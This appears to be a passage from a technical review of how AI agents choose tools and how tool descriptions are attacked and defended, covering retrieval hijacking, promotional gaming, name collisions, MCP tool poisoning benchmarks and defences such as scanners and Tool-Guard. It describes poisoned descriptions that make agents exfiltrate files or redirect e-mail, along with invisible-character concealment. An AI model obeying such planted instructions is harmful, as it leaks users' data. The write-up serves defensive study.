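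The researchers' decoding rule partly determined when the model called a tool. The model called one for 98.1% of the T-REx questions because the rule started a call whenever the marker for one was among the ten most likely next tokens. When the marker had to be the most likely token, the model called a tool for 40.3% of the questions and scored 47.8%. Under this stricter rule, it tended to skip the tool on questions it could answer without it. The looser rule raised the score, but the model no longer skipped the tool selectively.

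Schick and colleagues sampled every training call independently, so the model never learned to use one tool's result as another's input. It also couldn't take into account how much computation a call required. Adding a sixth tool would mean generating more data and training again. As with MRKL, this is inconvenient for the developer, but it also prevents outsiders from getting a tool chosen just by writing a good description of it.

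### Shortlists from a catalogue

Open standards such as MCP let anyone publish a tool, and nobody can retrain a model for each one, so models instead read about tools they have never seen. HuggingGPT, a research system from 2023, had a language model choose among published AI models by reading their descriptions. Gorilla and ToolLLM, from the same year, handled much larger collections of programming interfaces, with more than 16,000 in ToolLLM. Documentation for that many interfaces is far too long to fit in a model's context, so systems with large catalogues first search for a few promising tools.

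Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, set out the usual two steps formally. Let D = {d₁, …, dₙ} be the documents that describe the tools, and q the user's request. One encoder, f_q, turns the request into a vector (a list of numbers), and another, f_d, does the same for each document. Texts with related meanings get similar vectors. The retriever calculates a similarity score for every tool,

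Sim(f_q(q), f_d(dⱼ))

and puts the k highest-scoring documents on a shortlist, D_k. The language model E then reads the request and the shortlist and picks a tool:

d* = E(q, D_k)

A tool gets on the shortlist because its documentation resembles the request, and the model then compares the text that different suppliers wrote about their tools. Neither step involves running the tool or looking at its code.

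This works well when every supplier is honest. With a catalogue of 9,650 tools and a shortlist of five, the retriever always included a suitable tool, and GPT-4o picked one 98.14% of the time. With 199 tools, it always did. But each figure comes from 700 requests covering only seven tasks, so a company with hundreds of overlapping tools should expect more mistakes. It should also record the shortlists, since a model cannot choose a tool that the retriever left out.

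Shi, Yuan and colleagues then added a single malicious document to each catalogue, in an attack they call ToolHijacker. They wrote the document without access to the catalogue, the retriever, the model or the users' requests. GPT-4o chose the planted tool in 96.43% of cases with the smaller catalogue and 85.14% with the larger one.

The planted tool description had one part aimed at the retriever and another at the model. In a test on one task, the first part alone got the tool onto the shortlist every time, but the model chose it in only 5% of cases. The second part alone got it onto the shortlist in 65% of cases, and the model chose it in 63%. An honest model can therefore reject a tool whose description targets only the retriever, but this protection fails once the description also targets the model.

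Dai and colleagues later repeated the ToolHijacker attack on newer models. GPT-5 chose the malicious tool in 80.85% of cases on one set of tasks and 88.65% on another. Dai and colleagues' own attack, which is designed to make a malicious tool's description read like a legitimate one, reached 92.13% and 90.07%. Adding legitimate competitors helped little. In a further test, the attack still succeeded 75.88% of the time when three legitimate tools could do the job.

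Human reviewers may not notice anything wrong with these descriptions. Dai and colleagues asked people to rank six descriptions of a tool from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). The honest description averaged 4.03, and the one from their attack averaged 4.00.

### Descriptions as advertising

An attacker can gain an advantage with a simple method. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two tools with the same function and parameters, then added promotional text to one description. They ran every test in both orders because the order of the tools also has a large effect. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

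The table gives the ratio of correct uses of the edited tool to correct uses of the original.

| Text added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective function for the purpose | 4.41 | 3.19 |
| Instruction to call it whenever possible | 3.02 | 1.96 |
| The claim and the instruction together | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| Statement that it is actively maintained | 4.28 | 1.76 |
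| Claim that OpenAI trusts it | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| Claim of more than 100,000 users | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Example of how to use it | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Several of these, with a longer description | 12.19 | 11.22 |

The claim of effectiveness exploits trust as belief, and the instruction to call the tool exploits trust as authority. Each worked on both models, and combining them worked best. Reasoning before choosing a tool did not prevent this. Of the ten models tested, the reasoning model o4-mini was the most sensitive to the combination, using the promoted tools about 17 times as often as their competitors.

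Some of these edits are legitimate. Usage examples are good documentation, and a developer who maintains a tool may truthfully say so. But a false claim of maintenance influences the model's choice as much as a true one. Faghih and colleagues propose giving models a record of how each tool has behaved in use, kept by a trusted third party or agreed among many agents. This would expose tools that work badly, though a patient attacker could still build a good record before misusing the tool.

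In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) found that the parameter list can matter more than the description. They looked at 367,174 MCP tools and found 169 named send_email, which used 78 different sets of parameters. They then asked five models released in 2026 to choose between equivalent tools that differed in one field, balancing the order of the tools.

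To separate the effect of the field from the effect of position, Li and colleagues modelled the probability of choosing tool i as

Pr(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the more common version of the field (or, for descriptions, the more complete version) and 0 otherwise, and γᵢ is the effect of being in position i. All else equal, having the version coded 1 multiplies the odds of selection by e^β. The median size of β was 3.82 for parameter lists, which multiplies the odds by about 46, and 1.48 for server names, which multiplies them by about 4.

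In one comparison, renaming an e-mail tool's recipient field from "to" to "recipient_id" cut the tool's share of selections to 1–10%, while renaming it "receiver" left the share at 35–51%. A likely reason is that "recipient_id" suggests an internal identifier, while the users' requests contained e-mail addresses. That inference is reasonable given the ambiguous documentation, even though both tools would have worked.

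In the same study, however, when a request asked for a copy to go to a second person and only one tool could do that, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second. Models' choices do depend on whether a tool fits the request, and superficial details have the most influence when several tools fit equally well. Li and colleagues switched off or minimised the models' reasoning where they could, so agents that reason first might choose differently. A host can still avoid much of the problem by not offering two tools for the same job.

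### Two tools with one name

A host sometimes offers tools with the same name by accident. The June 2025 version of MCP required tool names to be unique within a server but not across servers. A host connected to two servers may have two tools called send_email, so a request meant for one server can go to the other.

Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, measured how often models choose an attacker's tool over a legitimate one. They connected five models to a legitimate server with a tool that fetches and stores a dataset, and to an attacker's server with one competing tool. They varied the competing tool's name, description and parameters, and ran 50 trials per model for each combination. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the model chose the attacker's tool, followed by the percentage in which it asked the user to clarify. In the remaining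 trials, it chose the legitimate tool.

| What the attacker's tool copied | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 20 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Name and description | 0 / 22 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 46 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Name and matching parameters | 0 / 22 | 28 / 0 | 60 / 22 | 12 / 0 | 40 / 0 |
| Name, description and matching parameters | 6 / 94 | 100 / 0 | 84 / 16 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
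| Matching parameters and a description with added claims of approval, under another name | 0 / 22 | 50 / 0 | 42 / 56 | 4 / 0 | 20 / 0 |

A shared name alone did little harm. The models detected parameters that did not fit the task, consistent with Li and colleagues' findings. When everything matched, three of the five models chose the attacker's tool every time, including in the 25 trials whose requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider.

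A model should choose each of two nearly identical tools about half the time. The score of 50 out of 50 therefore suggests that something else determined the choice, perhaps the order of the tools, which Anbiaee and colleagues do not report varying. The model might choose the attacker's tool less often in another position, but the user would still have no assurance of reaching the right supplier, because nothing the model could read identified it.

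Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked the user for clarification, which is the best a model can do without more information. But an attacker can exploit this caution by adding more tools. When the competing tools copied the description but had unsuitable parameters, increasing their number from one to ten raised Claude's clarification rate from 22% to 100%. Claude never selected the attacker's tools, but the user had to answer a question every time.

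Many hosts join the server's name to the tool's name, so that tools with the same name get different labels. This doesn't solve the problem in the table's last row, where the names were already different and claims of official approval still made several models more likely to choose a tool. A stranger can also give a server a reassuring name, since the name is only text.

The host is better placed than the model to solve this because it knows which connection each tool came through. It can send every e-mail request to the company's own provider and hide any other tool for sending mail. Anbiaee and colleagues recommend signed lists of tools and identifiers tied to a verified provider, with the host enforcing the match. A signature can establish who supplied a tool, but the supplier may still be dishonest.

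### Routers compared with loops

A router and a loop can use the same tools, but they make the choice at different times and on different evidence.

| Design | What makes the choice | What it reads | What a developer can test in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRKL | A separate router | The request, or another module's output | The module chosen and the values extracted, on requests with known answers |
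| Toolformer | The model, as its training has shaped it | The text so far | How often it calls each tool, and whether the calls help |
| Catalogue search | A retriever, then the model | The request and the tools' documentation | Whether the right tool reaches the shortlist, and whether the model picks it |
| ReAct-style loop | The model, at every step | The request, the tools' documentation and every earlier result | Complete runs, because each result can change the next choice |

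A router that reads only the user's request is easier to test, since each request has a right answer that does not depend on what other tools return. A malicious web page also can't influence the choice, because the router chooses before any tool has fetched the page. But this router can't react to what a tool returns, such as an invoice that turns out to be in pounds. A router that runs in a loop, choosing again after each result, can react, but a false or malicious result can also steer it to the wrong tool.

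A router can also work with a loop, reading the request and selecting a few tools that the loop then chooses among as results come in. If the user asks only for a summary of the morning's mail, the router can supply the mailbox reader and leave out the e-mail sender. A message in the mailbox may still mislead the model, but the model has no tool for forwarding anything. However, the router's mistakes now block legitimate work. If the user asks for the summary and adds "let Anna know if the meeting has moved", a router that overlooks the second request will leave out the e-mail sender, and the loop will be unable to finish.

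## Deciding whether to admit a tool and its description

A router can only choose among tools that someone has connected to the host. The model reads the description of every connected tool, so admitting a tool means admitting its description too. If the office assistant's developer wants to replace the calculator with a better one from a stranger's MCP server, they have to judge the new calculator's description as well as its arithmetic.

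### How a description reaches the model

The current rules are in *Tools*, part of the Model Context Protocol specification dated 28 July 2026. The host sends the server a tools/list request, and the server replies with an entry for each tool. Each entry has the tool's name, a description, and an input schema, which lists the parameters and can include a description of each. In the specification's weather example, the schema describes the location parameter as "City name or zip code". An entry can also have a display title, icons, an output schema that fixes the structure of results, and annotations that describe the tool's behavior.

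The host then copies the description into the context, usually word for word. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) inspected the code of eleven frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and found none that checked the description first. The description field has no restrictions on length or content.

Earlier versions of MCP began each connection with an initialize handshake. The July release dropped it so that any copy of a server can answer any request (Siddique, 2026, *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*). A host that vetted servers during the handshake must now vet them when the tools/list reply arrives.

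The specification separates what a program "must" do from what it "should" do, and "should" allows exceptions. The table lists the main duties that concern tools.

| | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Answer tools/list with the tools currently available; validate inputs; control access; limit the rate of calls; sanitise results | Keep its tool names unique; list tools in a stable order; announce changes to the list |
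| Host | Treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Show which tools the model can use; let a person refuse any call; ask before sensitive operations; show inputs before sending them; check results before the model reads them; log calls |

Most of what would protect a user from a bad server is only recommended (bottom right-hand corner). Requirements on the server don't help much, since a malicious server will ignore them.

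The rules also don't require the host to check what a description contains. Over HTTP, they do require it to reject a tool if a label that copies a parameter into the network headers breaks certain formatting rules. A host that follows every compulsory rule can therefore reject a tool because of a stray line break in one of these labels, but accept a description that contains an instruction to forward the user's mail.

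### What an untrusted hint is worth

Annotations include four yes-or-no hints about a tool's behaviour. A Model Context Protocol project blog post, written about a year after annotations were introduced, explains each hint's default and how a host might use it.

| Hint | Question it answers | Default | What the other value could let a host do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its surroundings unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation |
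| destructiveHint | Could its changes destroy something? | Yes | Skip the warning |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside parties? | Yes | Examine its results less closely |

A tool with no annotations counts as one that may delete things, do damage if called twice, and bring in text from strangers.

The maintainers disagreed about the value of these hints from the start. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if a host could trust it, but wondered how a host could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. They compromised by calling everything a hint, having hosts treat hints as untrusted by default, and letting each host decide how much weight to give them.

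The defaults support Hosmer's side of the argument. They already describe the worst case, so any hint that differs from its default gives the host a reason to take fewer precautions. A host that applies the defaults strictly therefore gains no safety from an untrusted source's hints and may lose some. But not all hosts apply the defaults strictly, and in those that don't, an untrusted source's hint that a tool is destructive may still prompt a useful warning.

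The project's post makes an exception for titles, on the grounds that the worst a false title can do is display a bad name. That is true only if the title never reaches the model. Shaikh and Montaruli tested one attack that put instructions in a tool's annotations, and it succeeded in 24.3% of runs.

The rule about trusted servers also depends on how a host decides which servers to trust. According to the post, most hosts trust every installed server. In such a host, whoever installs the calculator alone decides whether its hints are trusted. The post recommends using hints for convenience and firm controls, such as blocking a tool's network access, for anything that must be guaranteed.

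### Tool poisoning

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs disclosed that instructions in a tool's description could make agents leak private data. It named the technique tool poisoning and demonstrated it in Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor. Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description, so it can work even if the tool never runs.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, used a tool of this kind that correctly adds two numbers. But it has an extra text parameter that addition doesn't need, and its description directs the model to fill that parameter with the contents of private files and not to mention it. The user asks for a sum and gets the right answer, so checking the answer wouldn't reveal that the server had also received the files.

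A poisoned tool can cause harm without receiving the data itself. Its description can include a purported rule for other tools, as in the earlier case of the banking agent's backup tool. The agent then makes the harmful call to a tool the user trusts, using permissions the user granted for good reasons.

### What MCPTox measured

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, made the first large measurement of the problem. They took 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary request with a poisoned tool. They added the poisoned tool's description to the model's system prompt, alongside the descriptions of the server's real tools, and recorded which tool call the model wrote. An attack succeeded if the model used a real tool to carry out the malicious action.

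They ran the cases on 16 models, four of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 20 settings. The mean attack success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest, at 72.8%.

The attacks took three forms. In the first, the poisoned tool offered a common function, such as giving the time, and a request for that function triggered the harmful step. These attacks succeeded 36.7% of the time. In the second, the description was disguised as a background rule for some kind of task, such as handling files, and 26.7% of attacks succeeded. The third form altered a value in a call the user did want, such as the recipient of an e-mail, and had the highest success rate, at 46.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that these attacks are harder for a model to notice because the call itself matches the request. A person would probably find them harder to notice too, because if the user asks the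 office assistant to e-mail a supplier, an e-mail does go out with only the address wrong.

Every model explicitly refused fewer than 3% of the attacks. Wang and colleagues take this as strong evidence that safety training doesn't cover the problem, because reading a file or sending a message looks harmless in itself. But the refusal rate understates how well users were protected, since a model that ignores a malicious instruction also protects the user, and ignoring was the most common way for an attack to fail. In 18.9% of the failures, the model tried to call the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues counted these as failures because the attack was meant to be stealthy, but a user would hardly consider them safe.

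In these tests, more capable models were also often easier to fool, apparently because they follow instructions better. Reasoning raised the attack success rate on all four models tested with and without it. On the smallest, Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 14.0% to 41.8%.

### Why attacks written for results failed in descriptions

Wang and colleagues also took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an older test that plants them in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions instead. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the team's own attacks. With reasoning off, the rate was zero.

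They attribute the difference to timing. A tool result is the newest text in the context, so a bare command there arrives just as the model is deciding what to do next. The same command in a tool description is one entry in a long list that the model read before the user asked for anything, and nothing connects it to the user's task. The descriptions that worked specified when and why to take the harmful step, so the model treated it as part of the procedure.

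This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it directly. A direct test would add an occasion to the InjecAgent commands and change nothing else. The experiments also used only one model, with reasoning on and off.

This result and Syed and Yasaei's finding that the same instructions were far more effective in descriptions than in results can both be true. A description may give an instruction more authority, but a badly fitted instruction still has no effect there. A reviewer can therefore learn almost nothing about poisoned descriptions from a pass on a test made for tool results.

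### Models of 2026

The MCPTox models are now old. Shaikh and Montaruli ran a newer test in July 2026, with 18 models, 45 attacks and 12 ways of connecting a model to its tools (the eleven frameworks and a connection with no framework). The attacks covered descriptions, parameter lists, annotations and tool results, though 26 used the description. Over the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, the attack success rate was 22.9%. The table gives the rates for some of the models.

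| Model | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5 |
| GLM-5 | 24.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7 |

The finding that more capable models are easier to fool no longer holds in general. Anthropic's newest models in this test were the hardest to fool, while Mistral's became easier to fool with size and with each generation. Refusals have also changed, with Claude Opus 4.8 issuing 223 explicit refusals in 530 runs, each citing the poisoned description. Shaikh and Montaruli attribute the differences mainly to how much each company invests in training against such attacks. This is the most likely explanation, although they couldn't examine the training.

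The rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 followed 70.9% of the attacks in MCPTox and 3.6% here. Differences in wording, tools and the definition of success could each explain part of that gap. A developer should therefore use such tables to compare models within one test, not to predict how often a model will follow attacks elsewhere.

Shaikh and Montaruli defined success fairly broadly, counting any run in which the model issued a call containing the attacker's address or a planted secret, or in which the attacker's test server received a request. The secret demonstrably reached that server in 255 runs, about 3% of the total. This is a minimum, because in 1,067 other runs the call went to a stand-in tool that recorded it and sent nothing.

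A model may carry out an attack even after identifying it. Only ten attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, but in four of them the model first identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call. A host that searches the model's output for warnings would have found one in each of these four runs, but the data would still have gone out unless the host stopped the call.

The choice of framework mattered less overall than the choice of model. Nine of the 12 connections had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it doesn't allow two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the attacks before they reached any model. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about the missing checks to four vendors, which rejected all of them, so developers who want descriptions checked will have to add the check themselves.

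Models may be improving more slowly at resisting misleading descriptions that contain no obvious command. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the five attacks that relied on how the tool was presented, the older group called the malicious tool at average rates of 0% to 74%, and the newer group at 0% to 59%. Two attacks only needed the tool to be present, so its description could look fine and give the models no reason to reject it. Both groups called the tool at least 94% of the time in those attacks.

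### Reading the full text

The simplest check at admission is for a person to read all the text the model will receive. This takes a few minutes per tool and needs no special software. It can catch a crude attack, such as a calculator description that mentions private files.

But the host may not show the reader the whole text. Huang and colleagues tested seven applications in November 2025. Some showed descriptions on a settings page during installation but made them hard to see later. Claude Desktop and Cline, a coding assistant, asked for approval before a call and displayed every parameter, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values in full. An attacker can put stolen data at the far end of a long value, where few people will scroll. People who approve many calls a day also stop reading them (approval fatigue).

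*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes how an attacker can use invisible characters to put text in a tool's entry that the model receives but the approval screen doesn't display. Hiding the text can also make the attack fail, because the model still has to interpret the characters. Shaikh and Montaruli's attack with specially encoded characters failed in all 209 runs. A host can easily deal with the problem by removing invisible characters or displaying them as visible codes before anyone approves the tool.

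Subtle manipulation is harder to detect. Participants in Dai and colleagues' study rated a manipulative description roughly as suspicious as an honest one. Without the code, a reader also can't tell whether a claim such as "checks every formula for errors" is true.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the application matters more than the model. Cursor failed to stop any of their four attacks, while Claude Desktop blocked three and partly resisted the fourth. However, Cursor ran on its default choice of models and Claude Desktop on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the comparison doesn't separate the application's effect from the model's. Some of the blocked attacks failed only because the model refused, and a host loses that protection if its developer switches to a weaker model.

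There is better evidence that a host's standing instructions matter. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried a poisoned description on GPT-4o in a simple host, where it succeeded every time. When they replaced the host's one-line standing instructions with Cursor's, the success rate fell to 6.7%. Changing these instructions takes almost no effort, but it isn't a dependable defense. In Cursor itself, the same attack succeeded every time on Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3.

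### Scanners

A scanner is a program that examines a tool before the host admits it. The simplest kind searches descriptions for suspicious patterns, such as web addresses or commands. Shaikh and Montaruli built one that implements the usual recommendations. It rejected 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly rejected 9 of 125 harmless descriptions.

The scanner's usefulness depends on how common poisoning is. Huang and colleagues cite a survey of 1,899 open-source servers that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of them. As a rough illustration, suppose the same share of 1,000 descriptions were poisoned and the scanner performed as it did in the test. It would catch about 24 of the 55 poisoned descriptions and miss 31. It would also flag about 68 clean ones, so roughly three out of four alarms would be false. A person could review the 92 flagged descriptions much faster than all 1,000, but the 31 missed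 ones would appear to have passed inspection.

Zhao and colleagues tested two published scanners on 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, which mainly examines descriptions and possible data flows between tools, flagged four, all of which had poisoned tool descriptions. That is a poor score, but most of the attacks were in parts of the server that mcp-scan doesn't examine.

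The other scanner, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, has a language model read the server's code and configuration. It caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code and eight of the ten with dangerous launch commands. It did much worse on misleading text, catching four of the ten with poisoned tool descriptions. A scan cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes. The results could vary because they depended on a model's judgement.

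Scanning can itself be dangerous because mcp-scan has to start the server to obtain its descriptions, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan has finished. A developer should scan on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or private files. Both scanners may have improved since 2025, but an attacker can download them and keep rewording a description until it passes.

### Descriptions generated from code

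Another option is to throw the supplier's description away and write a new one from the tool's code. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTDESC*, automated this in three stages:

1. A program finds the function that runs when the model calls the tool and follows it to every other function it can reach. A language model then removes code that this tool never uses.
2. A language model writes a description from the remaining code. To keep the supplier from influencing it, the system first deletes all comments, cuts function and variable names to 20 characters, and removes promotional words from them.
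3. An agent tests each claim in the description by running the tool, and the system removes or corrects the claims that fail.

The last stage is necessary because models misread code. One of the tools writes formulas into a spreadsheet and rejects any formula that doesn't begin with an equals sign. The first draft of its description said that the tool adds a missing sign. When the agent entered a formula without the sign, the tool returned an error, and the system corrected the description.

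Replacing the supplier's tool descriptions with generated ones did not make the tools harder to use when Ye and colleagues tested 52 tools from 12 servers on 208 tasks. An agent completed 84.1% of the tasks with the original descriptions and 87.7% with the generated ones, on average over the four models that wrote them. That is an increase of 3.6 percentage points (the 4.3% in the paper's summary is the relative increase). Half of the tasks came from the generated descriptions, so the test may have favoured those descriptions a little.

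Many honest descriptions are poor. Seven of the 52 tools had no explanation of their parameters, and another 19 had only minimal descriptions. The spreadsheet tool's original description omitted that the tool blocks certain unsafe formulas. An agent that was blocked would switch to a more general tool and write the same unsafe formula. The generated description included the restriction, so the agent could decline the request at the start.

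The generated descriptions contained none of the malicious instructions or misleading claims from seven published attacks. Ye and colleagues then had a model rename the functions and variables in a copy of a tool over 15 rounds, to make the copy sound better than the original. The agent chose the copy in 44.7% to 67.4% of cases, with no upward trend. It would have chosen the copy about half the time if the names had no effect, so names can still have some influence.

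Producing a description takes little time or money. It took 25.7 seconds and $0.013 with Gemini 3 Flash, and 52 seconds and $0.106 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the most useful descriptions. The host does this once, at installation, and the new descriptions added only 0.3% to the average cost of running tasks.

The method needs the source code, however, and the current version handles only Python and TypeScript. Ye and colleagues had to drop eight of 20 randomly chosen servers because they were remote or required a paid account. Even published code is weak evidence of what a remote tool does, since the server may be running something else.

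They also assume that the code itself isn't malicious and leave the detection of malicious code to malware scanners. An e-mail tool that secretly copies every message to its supplier is therefore outside the method's scope. Stage 2 might reveal the copying if the code makes it obvious, but it can't be relied on to do so.

### Planning in isolation

A host can also admit a tool without settling whether its description is honest, and limit what the description can influence. Shi and colleagues, whose *Think Twice Before You Act* describes the poisoned backup tool, built a defence called Tool-Guard that does this. It keeps the tools in two groups, K₁ and K₂, and asks the model for the next step once with each group's descriptions:

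a₁ ~ π(a | m, D(K₁)) and a₂ ~ π(a | m, D(K₂))

Here π is the model, m is the record of the task so far, and D(K) is the set of descriptions for the tools in K. The model can also answer that no tool in the group is suitable. If both groups yield a usable call, Tool-Guard picks one by a fixed rule or at random.

Before the chosen call runs, a language model checks whether it fits the user's request and the steps taken so far, and whether its values come from the request or from earlier results. The model doesn't see the tool descriptions during these checks, so a poisoned description can't directly influence the result. If the call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves the called tool into K₁ and plans again.

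Suppose the user asks the office assistant to e-mail a total to Anna and supplies her address. At first, all four tools are in K₂. The calculator's poisoned description leads the model to address the e-mail to a stranger. The stranger's address appears in neither the request nor any result, so the call fails, and the e-mail sender moves to K₁. The model now plans the e-mail without seeing the calculator's description and uses Anna's address. Tool-Guard doesn't need to identify the poisoned tool, because it isolates the tool that the attack was using.

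In five runs on each of three models, the average attack success rate with Tool-Guard was between 0.40% and 1.54%. Shi and colleagues also let an automated attacker rewrite the descriptions to get around the checks. The best version succeeded in 15.45% of cases without Tool-Guard and 2.06% with it.

With GPT-4o and the checks but not the isolation, the attack success rate was 2.06%, the same as with the full system. However, the agent completed only 55.67% of its tasks when there was no attack, compared with 72.16% with the full system. The checks therefore stop the attacks, and the isolation lets the agent finish its work after a check has rejected a call.

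Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent and took about 3.7 times as long. The average banking task went from 4 seconds to 15. That delay may be acceptable when sending money but annoying when looking up a meeting. All the tests used models from 2025 or earlier. On a model that already resists nearly all the attacks Tool-Guard is meant to stop, the extra protection may not be worth the delay.

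The check on values also accepts any value that appeared in an earlier tool result. If a tool returns a forged supplier message containing a thief's account number, a payment to that account can pass the check. Tool-Guard protects against bad descriptions, but a host that uses it still has to check tool results.

### Vetted registries

The last option is to admit only tools from a list that someone else has checked and approved. Public listing sites don't yet provide such a list. More than 16,000 MCP servers were publicly available by August 2025, and Zhao and colleagues found that even the sites dedicated to them, such as Smithery and Glama, had no robust auditing.

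Automated scanners miss too much, so a trustworthy registry also needs people to read code, which is expensive. Any serious registry could afford the scans themselves. At $0.50 and ten minutes each, scanning 16,000 servers would cost about $8,000 and take one machine 111 days.

A company can keep a much shorter list for its own staff. Someone reviews each server once, and the host refuses to connect to any server that isn't on the list. Zhao and colleagues suggest levels of trust, with official or signed servers trusted more than community ones. Reviews take staff time and delay anyone who needs a new tool, and people who wait too long may connect one without asking. Approval also covers only the version reviewed, and suppliers can change a description afterward.

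These options address different problems, so a reviewer should ask which of them a particular host has covered.

| Choice | Instruction in the description | False or exaggerated claim | Harmful code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | Catches crude ones if the host displays everything | Rarely catches it without the code | No help |
| Pattern scanner | Catches some | Little help | No help |
| Scanner that reads code | Catches some | Weak | Catches most obvious cases |
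| Description from code | Removes it | Removes most | Assumes there is none |
| Isolated planning | Blocks most of the resulting calls | No help if the call fits the request | No help |
| Vetted registry | Depends on the reviewers | Depends on the reviewers | Depends on the reviewers |

The developer of a small assistant has simpler options than these. A developer can write a calculator in an afternoon instead of admitting a third party's. If the tool has to come from outside, the host can replace the supplier's description with two sentences that the developer wrote after trying the tool. This keeps the supplier's description out of the model's context, even for a remote tool whose code nobody can see, but the developer also has to rewrite the parameter descriptions, because the model reads those too.

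## Checking whether a tool's answer is true

A tool can be described honestly and still return false results. The web search that returned a year-old exchange rate for the euro invoice worked as described. The only protection is for the agent or the host to notice that the rate is wrong.

### Early experiments

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how models respond when a document contradicts an answer they would otherwise get right. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, and gave each model a document with the answer altered. GPT-4o repeated the document's wrong answer 60.8% of the time when its own answer was right, and Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time.

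They also counted how often a model made the opposite mistake of keeping its own wrong answer when the document was right. GPT-4o and Claude Opus each did this in about 4% of cases. A test needs both counts, because a model that ignored every document would never repeat a document's false claim.

One question asked for the maximum daily dose of a sedating drug, which is 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It changed its answer to match the document when the document gave 30 or 45, but went back to 20 when the document gave 300. In general, models adopted large errors less often than small ones, and they adopted the document's answer more often when they had assigned a low probability to their own.

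In *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun, Min and colleagues studied silent errors, in which a tool returns a wrong result without an error message. They gave five models 300 arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator, which changed a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign. The models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it, and often did much worse than without a calculator. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, warning it that the tool could be wrong and asking it to verify the output raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 86% to 89%.

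A confidence score and a checklist of possible errors helped about as much as the warning. However, Sun and colleagues calculated the score from the true answer and based the checklist on the errors they had planted. A developer would know neither the answer nor the errors in advance. Later researchers planted faults in many other tools. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares several of these experiments and finds that silent failures are consistently the hardest for agents to handle.

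### Three unreliable tools

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test on 14 recent models in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. The agents used web search, a sub-agent (a second language model that does part of the task and reports back) and a code executor, which runs programs the agent writes. The researchers let each tool produce a normal result, then altered the part that mattered to the answer.

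The web search test used 418 factual questions. The agents wrote their own queries, and another model rewrote the real search results to support a false answer, which was plausible, unrelated or invented. Plausible answers had once been true or were easy to confuse with the truth, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor. Unrelated answers came from other questions, so some results named the chancellor as "11". Invented answers were made-up names or absurd numbers.

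The sub-agent summarised papers and novels that the main agent had not seen. Yang and colleagues either replaced a main claim in the summary with a false one or added a false claim without changing the rest. For example, they altered a summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, a neural network design built on a mechanism called attention, so that it described a network built on convolution.

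The code executor worked on 300 problems with one operation each, such as a multiplication or a logarithm. Every number o in its output became

o′ = s × o × r or o′ = s × o ÷ r, where r = 1 + p/100

Here s is 1 or −1, so half of the results had the wrong sign. The error size, p, ranged from 1 to 100 for plausible errors and from 101 to 10,000 for large ones. For example, if the true result is 250 and p is 20, the executor returns 300, 208.333, −300 or −208.333.

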